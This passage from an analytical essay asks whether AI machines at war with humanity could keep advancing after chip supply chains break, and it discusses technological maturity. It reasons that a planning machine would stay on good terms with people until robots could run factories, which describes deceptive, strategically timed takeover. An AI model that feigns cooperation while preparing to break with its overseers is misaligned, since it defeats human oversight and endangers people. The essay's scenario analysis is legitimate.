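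A war could easily break this chain, since losing one essential link can stop production. Rebuilding it could take a very long time. Engineers worked on ASML's most advanced type of lithography for about three decades before factories used it to mass-produce chips in 2019. Technicians also carry much of the know-how in their heads, and they may be dead or on the enemy's side. Meanwhile the machines' existing chips would wear out, and machines, unlike people, need factories to produce another generation.

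Suppose the machines start with OpenAI's chips, which could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers by Chan and colleagues' central estimate. Suppose also that 10% of the remaining chips fail every year, that the machines can't replace any, and that software doesn't improve.

| Years without new chips | Chips still working | Software gain needed to make up the loss | Researchers the chips could run |
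|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | None | 20 million |
| 5 | 59% | 1.7 times | 12 million |
| 10 | 35% | 2.9 times | 7 million |
| 20 | 12% | 8.2 times | 2.4 million |
| 40 | 1.5% | 68 times | 300,000 |

An 11% annual gain in software efficiency would offset the decline, and algorithmic efficiency has recently tripled every year. That pace depended on growing numbers of staff and chips, so machines with a shrinking stock of chips would make slower progress. Even so, they could plausibly keep getting more intelligent for years after the last chip factory closed.

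Unlike the original engineers, they would also start with the technical literature and know which approaches had worked. They could begin with the much coarser chips of the 1970s or 1980s, which are far easier to make and good enough to control simple machinery, and use them to rebuild the industry step by step. After twenty years they could still have the equivalent of 2.4 million researchers working on the problem, but physical labor and materials would be scarce.

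The outcome therefore depends mostly on how much physical work robots could already do when the break came. With the robots of 2026, a long decline looks more likely. The Google DeepMind robotics model that sorted car parts failed about once in 25 attempts, and maintaining a lithography machine is much harder than sorting parts. If robots already ran the mines and factories, as in Davidson and MacAskill's second stage, the machines would lose much less by breaking with people. A machine that could plan ahead would presumably see this, and would have reason to stay on good terms with people until robots could do that work.

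A ruined supply chain is a better explanation than stories usually give for a long war in which the machines never improve. People's weapons depend on the same chip factories as the machines do, so both sides could lose the means to improve. But both sides' equipment would get scarcer and worse every year, and whichever side restored production first could pull ahead quickly.

### When there is nothing left to invent

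Technology could also stop advancing because it was complete. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom defines *technological maturity* as having economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. Such a civilisation could still build more of everything, write music or explore space, but it would have no important new abilities left to discover.

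Bostrom had earlier conjectured, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), that if scientific and technological work never effectively stops, people or their successors will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture includes no timescale, and its condition might not hold, because a permanent ban, a lost supply chain or extinction could end the work first.

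Some technologies are already fairly close to their limits. Commercial solar panels turn a little under a quarter of sunlight into electricity, and the theoretical maximum for any solar cell is about 87%, so even a perfect one would be less than four times as efficient. The large gap between the brain and Landauer's limit suggests that computing has much further to go. Fields would therefore mature at different times, and a civilisation might struggle to tell a real limit from a problem it had not yet solved.

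Two technologically mature civilisations could in principle fight for a thousand years with the same machines, because neither could invent anything better. This is one of the few ways technology could stand still permanently, as it does in the stories, without a ban or a collapse. But those machines would be the best that physics allows, and there is no reason to expect them to be about as intelligent as a person.
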